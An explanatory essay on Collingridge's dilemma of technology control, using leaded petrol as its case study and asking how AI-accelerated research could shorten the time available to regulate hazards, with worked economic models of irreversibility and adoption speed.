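# The Collingridge dilemma of control when AI speeds up innovation

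## Collingridge's dilemma of control

The Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control, is a problem in the governance of technology. David Collingridge, a researcher at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in Britain, described it in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can easily redirect a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms then to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, the technology has become hard to change. Scholars of innovation policy cite the dilemma constantly, but Genus and Stirling found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that they engage closely with his argument far less often. The dilemma matters again now that AI systems do part of scientific research. If discoveries in biotechnology, materials and weapons come faster, people could have less time, perhaps none, in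 which they know of a hazard and can still control it.

In a widely quoted sentence on page 19 of the book, Collingridge wrote that nobody can know enough about the harmful social consequences of a technology early in its life to warrant controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He was describing two problems. The information problem is that harms stay hidden while a technology is new, and the power problem is that change is hard once the technology is established. Waiting eases the information problem but makes the power problem worse, which is why he called it a dilemma.

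The word "warrant" matters because Collingridge claimed only that people know too little early on to justify intervening, which leaves room for early suspicions. How far their knowledge falls short depends on how much proof a society requires, and from whom.

The power problem arises from what Collingridge called entrenchment. Once a technology has spread, other technologies, firms and habits depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. Collingridge also saw other obstacles. Competition keeps rival firms or nations improving the same design instead of trying a different one, and big plants with long lead times cost a great deal to abandon.

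### Lead in petrol

Collingridge's example of entrenchment was the lead that oil companies added to petrol for most of the twentieth century. Needleman and Gee set out the chronology in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency. Herbert Needleman ran one of the studies that turned opinion against lead, and the industry attacked him for it, so the chapter is not a neutral history.

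A petrol engine compresses its mixture of fuel and air before the spark lights it, and a higher compression ratio gets more work out of the fuel. If the ratio is too high, some of the mixture ignites by itself, which engineers call knock. In 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped knock. Ethanol worked too. According to Bill Kovarik's *ETHYL*, three grams of the lead compound in a gallon of petrol had the same effect as about a pint and a half of ethanol. In October 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on a blend that was 30 per cent alcohol. GM and DuPont rejected ethanol as less profitable, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

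In October 1922, before leaded gasoline first went on sale, Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General asked GM about the danger. Midgley replied that the company had no experimental data but was confident that the average street would be free of detectable lead. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead works in New Jersey, and another 35 showed severe neurological symptoms.

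At a conference the Surgeon General called in Washington in May 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Collingridge described the same dilemma fifty-five years later. Frank Howard spoke for the Ethyl Corporation, which GM, DuPont and Standard Oil had created to make the lead additive. He called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. After that, the doctors had to prove that the additive was dangerous, although they had wanted the company to prove that it was safe.

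Sales of leaded petrol stopped while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, and leaded petrol was back on sale within a year. The company and the Surgeon General's office agreed a limit on lead content in 1926 and a higher one in 1959. Splitter, Pawlowski and Wagner (2016) point out in *A Historical Analysis of the Co-evolution of Gasoline Octane Number* that neither limit was ever legally binding.

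Dependence then grew through a series of decisions that each made sense to the people making them. Car makers raised compression ratios because the fuel now allowed it. The US Department of Energy's *Engine Compression Ratio and Gasoline Octane Rating Diverge* (2018) shows that the average compression ratio of new vehicles and the octane rating of petrol (its resistance to knock) rose together from the 1920s to the 1970s. The department attributes the rise in octane to better refining as well as lead. Engines built for the higher-octane fuel would knock on the old fuel.

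Fuel standards developed in the same years. Engineers in the early 1920s had no common measure of knock. In 1927 Graham Edgar proposed comparing all fuels with a pair of reference fuels, and this work led to the octane scale. The scale does not require lead, but engine designers and refiners now worked to the same octane number, and lead was a cheap way to reach it.

Refiners came to depend on lead additives, which Splitter and colleagues describe as a complement to the new refining processes of the mid-twentieth century. A refiner who gave up lead had to find the missing octane elsewhere, and the cost of doing so became a political argument against reducing it. In November 1975 the environment committee of the European Parliament declined to back a cut to 0.15 grams of lead per litre in regular petrol, because industry would have to invest heavily and cars would burn more fuel.

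The retail trade also became locked in. By 1937 at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained the additive, and only one major brand did not use it. The Ethyl Corporation refused to let dealers sell its product wholesale if they blended alcohol into other fuels, until it lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1940. Knowledge of the alternative also faded. When Thomas Reed of MIT began to investigate alcohol fuel in 1974, he did not know that anyone had tried it before.

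### Why removal took so long

The committee of 1925 urged the Public Health Service to keep studying the question. The Service never did, and for about 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and GM paid for all the research on the additive. Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who ran their laboratory, compared exposed workers with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless. He later found it in Mexican villagers too and took this as confirmation. Genus and Stirling describe a "Kehoe" problem in Collingridge's work on expertise, meaning that a few experts can come to dominate a whole field of research.

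The geochemist Clair Patterson, an outsider who had measured the Earth's age, broke that hold. In 1965 he published evidence that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, which meant that Kehoe's "unexposed" groups had been exposed too.

The initial reason for removing lead from petrol was to protect catalytic converters, not public health. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, announced in 1970 that it would fit converters to meet the new Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its own limits on lead in 1973 on health grounds. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, then lost on appeal in 1976. Needleman recalled a DuPont scientist telling him over dinner that the company had never developed a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales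 to level off, which would not justify spending 100 million dollars on research.

After the courts had ruled, cars that ran on leaded fuel stayed on the road, and lead levels in the air fell as owners scrapped them. The United States completed its phase-out only in 1995. In Europe, Germany cut the lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Britain, home to the largest European plant making the additive, planned a cut to 0.4 for 1976 and then postponed it. Western Europe went lead-free between 1995 and 2000.

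Entrenchment may explain only part of this delay. Engines and refineries did depend on lead. But industry had warned that the German phase-out would be expensive, while an analysis in Needleman and Gee's chapter estimated its macroeconomic cost at close to nothing. The belief that change would be "costly and slow" therefore rested partly on claims by the people who would have to pay for it, as well as on real features of the technology.

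### Why the information problem goes deep

Collingridge thought the difficulty went beyond negligence, though one could read the lead case as plain negligence, since there were warnings from 1922. He wrote that a technology's future depends on "a whole bundle of unknown factors", and its effects come as much from how people use it and what grows up around it as from the technology itself.

Physicians had known for centuries that lead is a poison, but in 1925 nobody could measure the dose that would reach a child living beside a road network that did not yet exist. That year's committee warned that widespread use of leaded petrol might create conditions very different from those it had studied. The committee was right. In Europe alone, lead emissions from road traffic rose from an estimated 31,000 tonnes in 1955 to 119,000 tonnes in 1975.

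The harm was also detectable only across large numbers of people. In 1979 Needleman and his colleagues measured the lead in milk teeth from more than 2,000 children and compared it with how the children had developed. Children with more lead had lower intelligence scores, by about five points on average, a difference no doctor would notice in a single patient. Researchers could find it only by studying a population that had already breathed and swallowed lead, so the evidence that would have justified control in 1925 could not be collected until people had been exposed.

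Better forecasting may not help, because forecasts can change what they predict. In Collingridge's example, energy planners assume high growth in demand to be safe and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful energy and use more of it, so the forecast appears correct. He concluded that societies should spend less effort on predicting harm and more on keeping technologies easy to correct.

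### Three assumptions

Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions in the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and doubt all of them. Their argument is general, but the history of lead provides a counterexample to each.

The dilemma assumes that innovation moves in a line from science to product to market, so that early and late are distinct and control only gets harder. Liebert and Schmidt reply that innovation runs through networks, and that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Control can also get easier with time, as it did for lead in gasoline. In 1950 almost everyone who mattered in the American car industry had a stake in the additive, but twenty years later GM opposed it because of the catalytic converter.

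Collingridge's dilemma counts only factual predictions of consequences as knowledge. Liebert and Schmidt argue that people can also judge a technology by its purposes and potential, and can do so from the start. In 1922, for example, Clark had no data on exhaust in city streets, but he reached the correct conclusion because he knew what the compound was and that people planned to burn it there.

The dilemma treats control as belonging to outsiders, above all politicians. Liebert and Schmidt would also include researchers and others inside the process. Leaded petrol would have been easiest to avoid between 1921 and 1923, when Midgley and his employers chose between ethanol and lead without any legislator taking part.

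These objections weaken the dilemma without removing it, and Liebert and Schmidt themselves doubt that anyone can eliminate it completely. If anything, the lead case is worse than the one Collingridge described, because early knowledge helps only if someone is obliged to act on it. People had good grounds for worry early on, and they sat in the same room as the people who could act. The additive still went on sale because the doubters had to prove harm, while the sellers did not have to prove safety.

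### Research with AI

In AI-accelerated research, AI systems do some of the tasks faster or more cheaply than people would. These are mostly computer tasks, such as searching the literature, writing code, analysing data, and proposing molecules or materials to try. Growing a cell culture still takes bench time, and a study of how children develop over ten years cannot be shortened.

Such a speedup is asymmetric, with some processes accelerating while others keep their old pace. The lead additive in gasoline went on sale two years after its discovery. The build-out, from first use to entrenchment, took about fifteen years. The latency, from first use to visible harm, lasted more than forty if Patterson's evidence of 1965 marks its end, and American institutions then took another thirty to finish removing the additive. The time left for control depends on how such intervals compare. Faster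 research shortens the time from idea to product. It may also reveal harms sooner, which would ease the information problem, or it may mainly speed up the spread that makes them hard to undo.

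## How faster research changes the time left for control

The control window for a technology is the time between the date when people know enough about a harm to act and the date when they lose the practical ability to act. It has to be at least as long as the response time, which is how long institutions need to decide on a control and enforce it. Faster research can move either date, so its effect on the window depends on how both dates move.

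### A model of the window

The model below is an illustration made for this text. Its numbers are invented and round, to keep the arithmetic easy. It has five quantities:

- Development (D) runs from the start of work to first use and takes 12 years.
- Build-out (B) runs from first use to entrenchment and takes 18 years.
- Latency (L) runs from first use to visible harm and takes 10 years.
- Hazard research (H) is study that can establish the harm without waiting for use to reveal it. It takes 10 years.
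- Response time (R) is 6 years.

Suppose people can learn of a technology's harm only by using it. Work begins in year 0, and first use comes after D = 12 years. The harm shows L = 10 years after first use, in year 22, and the technology becomes entrenched B = 18 years after first use, in year 30. The window for control is (D + B) − (D + L) = B − L, or 8 years. Institutions need six years to impose control, so they have two years to spare.

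If hazard research begins on the same day as development, people learn of the harm after H years instead, and the window is D + B − H. The table shows the window for both situations at different speeds, and for a hazard that lies in the design.

| Case | Calculation | Window (years) | At least 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm learned only from use | 18 − 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Harm learned only from use, development ten times faster | 18 − 10 | 8 | Yes |
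| Harm learned only from use, build-out three times faster | 6 − 10 | −4 | No |
| Harm learned in advance | 12 + 18 − 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Harm learned in advance, everything except response ten times faster | 1.2 + 1.8 − 1 | 2 | No |
| Hazard in the design | 12 − 10 | 2 | No |
| Hazard in the design, everything except response ten times faster | 1.2 − 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Hazard in the design, ten times faster, hazard research starts six years early | 1.2 − 1 + 6 | 6.2 | Just |

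If a technology's harm shows only in use, faster invention doesn't change the time left to control it. Cutting development from 12 years to 1.2 brings first use, visible harm and entrenchment forward by the same 10.8 years, so people still have eight years to respond between visible harm and entrenchment.

A faster build-out is much more dangerous. If the harm takes ten years to appear and the response takes another six, the build-out has to last at least 16 years for the response to come before other industries depend on the technology. The original 18 years left only two to spare. If firms spread the technology three times faster, other industries depend on it after six years, four years before the harm appears.

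Hazard research that starts alongside development produces results in year 10, two years before anyone uses the technology. The window is then 20 years. The length of development now affects the window, because hazard research can run while the technology is still in the laboratory.

If everything except the response speeds up tenfold, those 20 years shrink to two, which is too short for institutions that still need six. Any speedup above about 3.3 leaves less than six years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this kind of imbalance asymmetric acceleration.

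Hazard research may also lag. If development and build-out run ten times faster while hazard research still takes ten years, perhaps because it depends on long observation of animals, the window is 3 − 10, or minus seven years. If only hazard research runs ten times faster, the window grows to 29 years. Knowing that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to tell whether the window shrinks or grows.

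Some designs are hazardous in themselves. For example, a recipe for a dangerous substance can do harm as soon as it leaks, before any industry grows up around it. There is then no build-out period, and people can lose control on the day development ends. The window for control is only two years even at the ordinary pace, and about ten weeks at ten times that pace.

A six-year head start for hazard research brings the window back to 6.2 years, nearly all of which is the head start itself. At the ordinary pace, a four-year head start would have been enough, but as everything else speeds up, the required head start approaches the full response time. Somebody would also have to choose what to study before anyone had begun to build it, which brings back the information problem.

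### What the model leaves out

People lose control gradually, as each new factory or habit makes change more expensive, but the model treats entrenchment as a single date after which control is impossible. Leaded petrol became entrenched about 27 years before its harm was visible, a window of minus 27 years, yet the United States still removed the lead. A window that is too short therefore means late and expensive control more often than no control, at least for harms that stop when use stops.

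The word "irreversible" is also too broad on its own. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. The practical questions are how hard a step is to undo and how much of the harm would remain.

The dates are also uncertain, so a window that looks safe on average may still be too short. If the latency is equally likely to be 5 or 15 years, it still averages 10 years and the window still averages 8. But the actual window is either 13 years or 3, so institutions respond too late half the time. Nobody knows the latency of an unknown harm in advance, so planners cannot calculate the window when it would be most useful.

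Response time varies too, even for one product in one country. American sales of leaded petrol stopped within a year of the sudden deaths in New Jersey, but action on the slow harm to children took decades. A model with R fixed at six years cannot capture that difference.

The five quantities can also influence each other. A faster build-out exposes more people sooner, so a rare but immediate side effect may show up earlier. That would shorten the latency and restore part of the lost window for control. Faster build-out helps much less with a slow poison, whose effects take years of exposure to appear no matter how many people take it in.

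### The value of waiting

The model counts years but leaves out the benefits people lose when they delay a technology, and a longer window may not be worth that loss. Economists worked on this trade-off before Collingridge wrote his book. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to preserve or develop land when development is permanent and its consequences are uncertain. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The result, which economists call the irreversibility effect, is that someone who expects to learn more later should commit less now.

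In an example with invented numbers, a firm can release a new compound now or in the next period. Releasing it now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period, the compound has an 80 per cent chance of proving safe and earning 50, and a 20 per cent chance of proving harmful and costing society 100. Nobody can recall it after release, and the example leaves out interest.

Releasing the compound now has an expected value of 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 30. If the firm waits, and researchers find out by the second period whether the compound is safe, the firm releases it only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 = 40. Waiting is better by 10, although releasing now also has a positive expected value.

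An analyst who assumes the firm will know no more in the second period than it does today would value waiting at only 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 and wrongly conclude that the firm should release at once. This calculation leaves out another 20 of quasi-option value, Arrow and Fisher's term for the value of being able to use information that arrives later. In this example, it equals the expected loss that waiting avoids, 0.2 × 100.

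*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) uses the same kind of model to show that the decision-maker should wait if the first-period gain is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Here the gain is 10 and the expected harm is 20, so the firm should wait. If the first-period gain were 25, immediate release would be worth 45 in total and waiting 40, so the firm should go ahead. Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversibility lowers the benefits of a step, which people should then weigh against its costs "in the usual way". They did not argue that people should avoid every irreversible step.

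Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the land problem is mathematically the same as a firm's option to postpone an investment, which has value only because the firm expects to learn while it waits. If no research takes place during a pause, the firm loses 10 and the compound is just as uncertain as before.

Economists dispute how widely the effect holds. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the scale of a project. Later economists, beginning with Epstein in 1980, gave conditions for other cases and argued that the effect often fails. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply that those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold even where the conditions are not met. Fisher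 was defending his own result. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also supports the view that the effect holds widely, but identifies an exception when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found that people's choices in the laboratory strongly supported Henry's result.

### When only use can teach

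Learning that comes only from use is a harder problem. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of a project from information that people get only by going ahead with it. For example, somebody has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann accept that in such cases the argument for waiting no longer holds, and the argument for at least some development gets stronger. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* illustrates the point with the release of genetically modified organisms.

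A small trial can sometimes solve this. Suppose the firm in the example releases a tenth of the compound, and this is enough to show whether it is safe. The firm earns 1 in the first period. If the compound is safe, the firm expands to full scale and earns 50. If not, the harm is 10 instead of 100. The trial is worth 1 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = 39, almost as much as waiting for free information.

If the trial is too small or too short to reveal anything by the second period, it is worth only 1 + 20 = 21, while releasing everything at once is worth 30. Long latency therefore makes full release look sensible, and people learn of the harm too late to recall the compound. The 1925 committee had a similar problem with its seven-month study of leaded petrol.

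Fisher and Hanemann think that this situation is less common than it appears. They argue that people usually learn about environmental damage from separate scientific research, and learn little from the development itself. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of native plants without anyone clearing the land. How far this is true of a new technology is an empirical question. In the window model, the answer determines whether there are 20 years of advance warning or only the 8 years that use allows.

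### Faster growth and slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the value of waiting to a technology that keeps improving. They wrote with generative AI in mind, but the model is general. Each sector of the economy can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage forever.

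Each year without a disaster gives society reason to think one is less likely, so it becomes reasonable for more sectors to adopt the technology. Under the model's main assumptions, a planner should therefore spread it slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

The surprising result concerns speed. One might expect a faster-improving technology to justify faster adoption, because delay gives up more output. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the reverse can be true. In simplified form, a sector should switch when

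N − O > pλη × [O / (ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − G)]

where N and O are this year's output from the new and old technologies, and G and g are their growth rates. The probability that a disaster lies ahead is p, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike. The chance that the sector could not switch back is η. Damage per unit of the new technology's output is δ, and ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value output a year later.

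The left side is this year's gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck after a disaster. That loss is the old technology's output, which the sector can no longer produce, plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. The growth rate G matters because damage grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows at 2.6 per cent a year and 500 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth also makes a short delay less important, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

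In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption of a new technology takes longer when that technology grows faster. The old technology grows at 2 per cent. The new one has a 20 per cent initial probability of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average and do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. If no disaster occurs, its probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

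However, the first sectors should switch earlier when the technology grows faster, because it is worth some risk sooner. With the same numbers, they should switch after about 9 years at the higher growth rate and about 18 at the lower one. But Acemoglu and Lensman prove that after a certain date, faster growth means less adoption, and that this date comes earlier the faster the technology grows.

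Acemoglu and Lensman's result that faster growth makes slower adoption optimal depends on several assumptions, and the most important is the size of the damage. After a disaster, the new technology must do at least as much harm as its output is worth. In sectors where the harm is smaller, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal. The abstract of their 2023 working paper omitted this condition, and the published abstract added that damage must be "large". If the size of the damage is unknown, any chance that it will be large lengthens the optimal delay.

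Damage must also grow in proportion to what the technology can do. That is plausible for misuse, since a better tool also helps criminals more, but less plausible for a side effect such as toxicity, which need not rise as a material gets stronger. People must also be unable to prevent misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman say that if regulation or something else can prevent it, faster adoption may become optimal.

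The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. It leaves out hazard research and any extra learning from wider use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports Joshua Gans's finding that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's finding that speed can lower total risk when standing still is also dangerous.

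The last assumption limits how well the model applies to AI-driven speedups. The new technology must grow more slowly than the discount rate, or the value of the future becomes infinite and the calculation breaks down. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, the model covers only growth of less than 4 per cent a year. The result is strongest just below that limit, where adoption falls almost to zero. The model does not cover a world in which research runs ten times faster and output speeds up with it.

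Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with uses that are profitable for them but worst for everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Both require a regulator to know roughly where the harm would be greatest, which is less demanding than predicting the harm itself.

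### A limit on speed

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology both by waiting and by scaling up its use. The firm chooses how far to scale up in each period and can never scale back down. The regulator knows no more than the firm and often less. The firm may also gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from failure.

In the model, the best policy is a cap on how far the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. The cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows, across the range of preferences considered. A firm that goes slower than the cap does no harm, because going slower keeps open the option of stopping. If the number of possible scales is finite, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want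 to follow later.

A cap on the pace of scaling lengthens the build-out. In the window model, if a harm takes ten years to appear and the response takes another six, the build-out must last at least 16 years, and a regulator could set the cap to match. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow scaling gives people time to develop protection, such as vaccines or new legal rules, so a cap is useful even when there is nothing left to learn.

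The regulator in their model can see how far the firm has scaled up and can impose a penalty heavy enough to stop it. Real regulators often can't do one or both of these things. A cap also works only if the technology has to be scaled up before it becomes dangerous. If the hazard lies in the design, there is no build-out to slow, and regulators can limit only the pace of research.

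## First view: keep technologies correctable instead of forecasting harm

Collingridge's advice for dealing with the dilemma was to forecast less and choose technologies whose mistakes people could find and undo, though most people who cite the dilemma leave this out. If he was right, then as research speeds up, people should focus less on predicting further ahead and more on whether they can still reverse their decisions.

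Collingridge took this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists never prove a theory and make progress by finding errors. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge applied the same reasoning to decisions. Nobody can justify a decision about a new technology in advance, because nobody can list all the outcomes, let alone their probabilities. People can only watch for signs that they decided wrongly. Collingridge called this monitoring, and he wanted it to continue after a technology was established.

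### What makes a decision correctable

A decision is correctable, or "corrigible" in Collingridge's term, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it quickly at little expense. Suppose a hospital tries a new disinfectant on one ward and the nurses record rashes every week. If patients react badly, the nurses find out within days and switch back to the old disinfectant, which is still in the cupboard.

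The control cost is the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Suppose a town can heat its houses with a central plant that costs 100 million pounds to build or with small boilers that cost 10 million to install but burn more fuel. If the choice proves wrong after a year, the town loses up to 100 million on the plant or 10 million on the boilers. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred the option with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they abandon it.

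Flexibility means keeping options open. A bus company with both diesel and electric buses can use more of either kind when fuel prices change, while a company with only one kind has to buy a new fleet to switch. For the same reason, Collingridge favoured many small units of production over a few large ones.

A system is insensitive to error if people can find and fix a mistake so quickly that the result hardly differs from that of the right choice. If a city puts ten buses on a route that needs thirteen, passengers stand for a fortnight until it adds three more, which barely matters over ten years. If the city builds its metro platforms too short, the problem lasts for decades.

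Collingridge regarded correctability, ease of control and flexibility as three ways of stating the same rule. He admitted that following it usually costs money. For example, the small boilers burn more fuel every winter, whether or not the town ever needs to reverse its decision.

### Why people choose the opposite

The first of Collingridge's four obstacles is the hedging circle, his name for self-fulfilling forecasts of energy demand. Planners count the cost of a shortage but never see the cost of a power station that nobody needed. A large central station therefore looks safer to them than insulation or small local generators.

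Competition has a similar effect because it keeps rivals improving the same design. Once the leaders of a firm or country see that design as the future, stopping looks like surrender, especially in arms competition.

Expert dogmatism protects a technology from criticism. In Collingridge's account, the experts who know most about it usually work for the large organisations that own it, and they tend to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical. Official secrecy and unequal funding make their errors harder to find. He thought experts would always disagree, did not expect to find neutral ones, and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates.

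The last obstacle is scale, which Collingridge recognised by long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. According to Genus and Stirling, he applied these signs to system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Such technologies may be cheap to run, but changing them takes years and a great deal of money.

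Collingridge's main example was nuclear power. In a 1983 book he reviewed its history in Britain, the United States and France and concluded that mistakes in adopting it were bound to be costly and slow to correct. He thought the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, was even worse, and wanted research on it to end.

But large, expensive nuclear plants run by specialists suited states that wanted central control of energy. Governments had not simply overlooked the plants' inflexibility when they adopted them. Advice to prefer flexible technologies has little effect on decision-makers who have reasons to want inflexible ones.

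### What later writers left out

Responsible innovation is a movement among researchers and public funders, including the European Union, that asks scientists to consider the social effects of their work from the start. Writers in the movement often begin from the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling found that when these writers discuss Collingridge's remedy, they usually reduce it to monitoring and searching for errors, and pay much less attention to the hedging circle, competition, dogmatism and scale.

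Genus and Stirling fear that, as a result, people discuss how to introduce a technology well when they should first discuss whether to choose a different one. Genus and Stirling would judge a new technology by qualities that anyone can check today, asking whether people can adopt it in small steps and reverse them, and whether those it affects have a say. Governments would then have to give up subsidies and tax breaks for a favoured technology and keep several alternatives available.

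They also criticise Collingridge. He wanted the groups affected by a technology to share power, each with a veto, but he did not explain who counts as affected or how weak groups could hold their own against strong ones. He paid too little attention to institutions, and his word "control" makes technology sound like a machine with a lever. Small steps also fit badly with problems such as climate change, which call for fast and widespread change. Genus and Stirling reply that many small steps can add up to a large change, but they concede that the tension remains.

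A more basic worry is that the remedy forbids too much. Liebert and Schmidt write in a note to *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* that people might stop developing new technologies altogether if they took Collingridge’s criteria seriously.

### The search for the right moment

In *A forensics of wishing* (2010), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to treating the dilemma as a problem to solve. People who assess technologies for governments often do this by looking for the moment when they know enough to act and can still do so. Nordmann thinks this search is confused because it requires people today to know remote outcomes well enough to redesign them. He accepts that people produce the future, but he distinguishes creating the conditions for it from steering it. In his view, assessors who promise to shape the future share the overconfidence of the engineers they are supposed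 to examine.

Nordmann notes that Collingridge did not make this mistake, because he relied on continuing control and not on foreknowledge. Nordmann thinks societies cope in a way close to what Collingridge described, by trying something new, observing the effects, adjusting and observing again.

His alternative is to study the promises people are making about a technology now. An assessor could visit a laboratory, read its funding proposals and ask what wish the researchers hope to fulfil and what they imagine fulfilling it would be like. This doesn't require predicting what will happen in fifteen years. It can expose a foolish or harmful purpose, but it can miss other dangers, because a researcher with an admirable purpose can still make a dangerous substance.

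The objection is also weaker against modest predictions. To decide that a dangerous virus should stay in a sealed laboratory, people need to know only that it would probably spread if it escaped. They can know that without knowing anything else about the society outside.

### How much correctability to buy

Croy explains a difficulty with Collingridge's rule. Correctability costs money, and people need some idea of how likely and how serious mistakes will be to decide how much to spend on it, but Collingridge denied that they could have any.

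In an invented example, a large plant costs 100, and its owner loses all of it if the plant turns out to be a mistake. A set of small units costs 130 over the same period if all goes well, but the owner can stop after spending 20 if it does not. If p is the probability of a mistake, the expected cost of the small units is 130 × (1 − p) + 20p, or 130 − 110p, which is below 100 only if p is greater than about 27 per cent. A buyer who doesn't know whether p is 5 or 50 per cent cannot tell whether the flexible choice is worth its price.

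Croy adds that in total ignorance there would be no reason to prefer the correctable path. He also doubts that people can simply maximise their options, since every decision closes some and opens others. People want more good options, and they have to predict something to recognise which ones are good.

In a 1982 book, Collingridge argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what conditions it will face. This is partly right. People can see before construction starts that a plant will take ten years to build and will serve only one purpose, so they can rank technologies by correctability without a forecast. They need rough odds of harm only to decide how much to pay for correctability, and those odds are much easier to estimate than a particular harm is to forecast.

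Croy's conclusion is more moderate than Collingridge's. He argues that at least some versions of a technology under development should be correctable, and that people should develop it slowly and monitor it from the start. He also points out that ignorance comes in degrees. In 1908 nobody could have predicted how cars would affect the air, but by 1990 people could predict the effects of an electric car far better, because they had lived with cars for most of a century.

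### Forty years of managing risk

The record of risk management shows where such knowledge has been good enough. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed about forty years of that record, mostly in the United States. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) argues that the dilemma is real but much less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. He describes three types of issue that industrial democracies have handled well and three that they have handled badly.

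| Type of issue | Early knowledge of the harm | Means of control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Handled well* | | | |
| New technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Good | Ordinary regulation, often late | Exhaust fumes, industrial waste |
| Precaution built into equipment and routines | Limited | Strong | Nuclear power, civil aviation |
| Danger from the research itself | Very poor | Very strong | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders |
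| *Handled badly* | | | |
| Newly identified mechanism of harm | Poor until the discovery | Weak, because use is already widespread | Ozone depletion, acid rain |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Poor | Weak, because users are many and scattered | Smartphones, climate engineering |
| Loosely defined technology | Poor | Weak, because rules miss their target | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, AI |

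Most of the successes involve a familiar mechanism of harm. Chemists know what a new kind of engine will release when it burns fuel, and what those gases do to lungs. Regulators still tend to act late. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone cleaned them up, but the case for control became easier to win as the number of cars grew and engineers showed that cleaner ones were affordable. Parson adds that this counts as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay.

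Nuclear power is the most difficult case for Collingridge, who thought it showed his dilemma more clearly than any other technology. Parson regards its safety record as a remarkable success. He puts projected radiation deaths at zero for the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and, among the public, at close to zero for the 2011 Fukushima accident, although by his count the Fukushima evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and a United Nations estimate projected some 4,000 later cancer deaths. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010.

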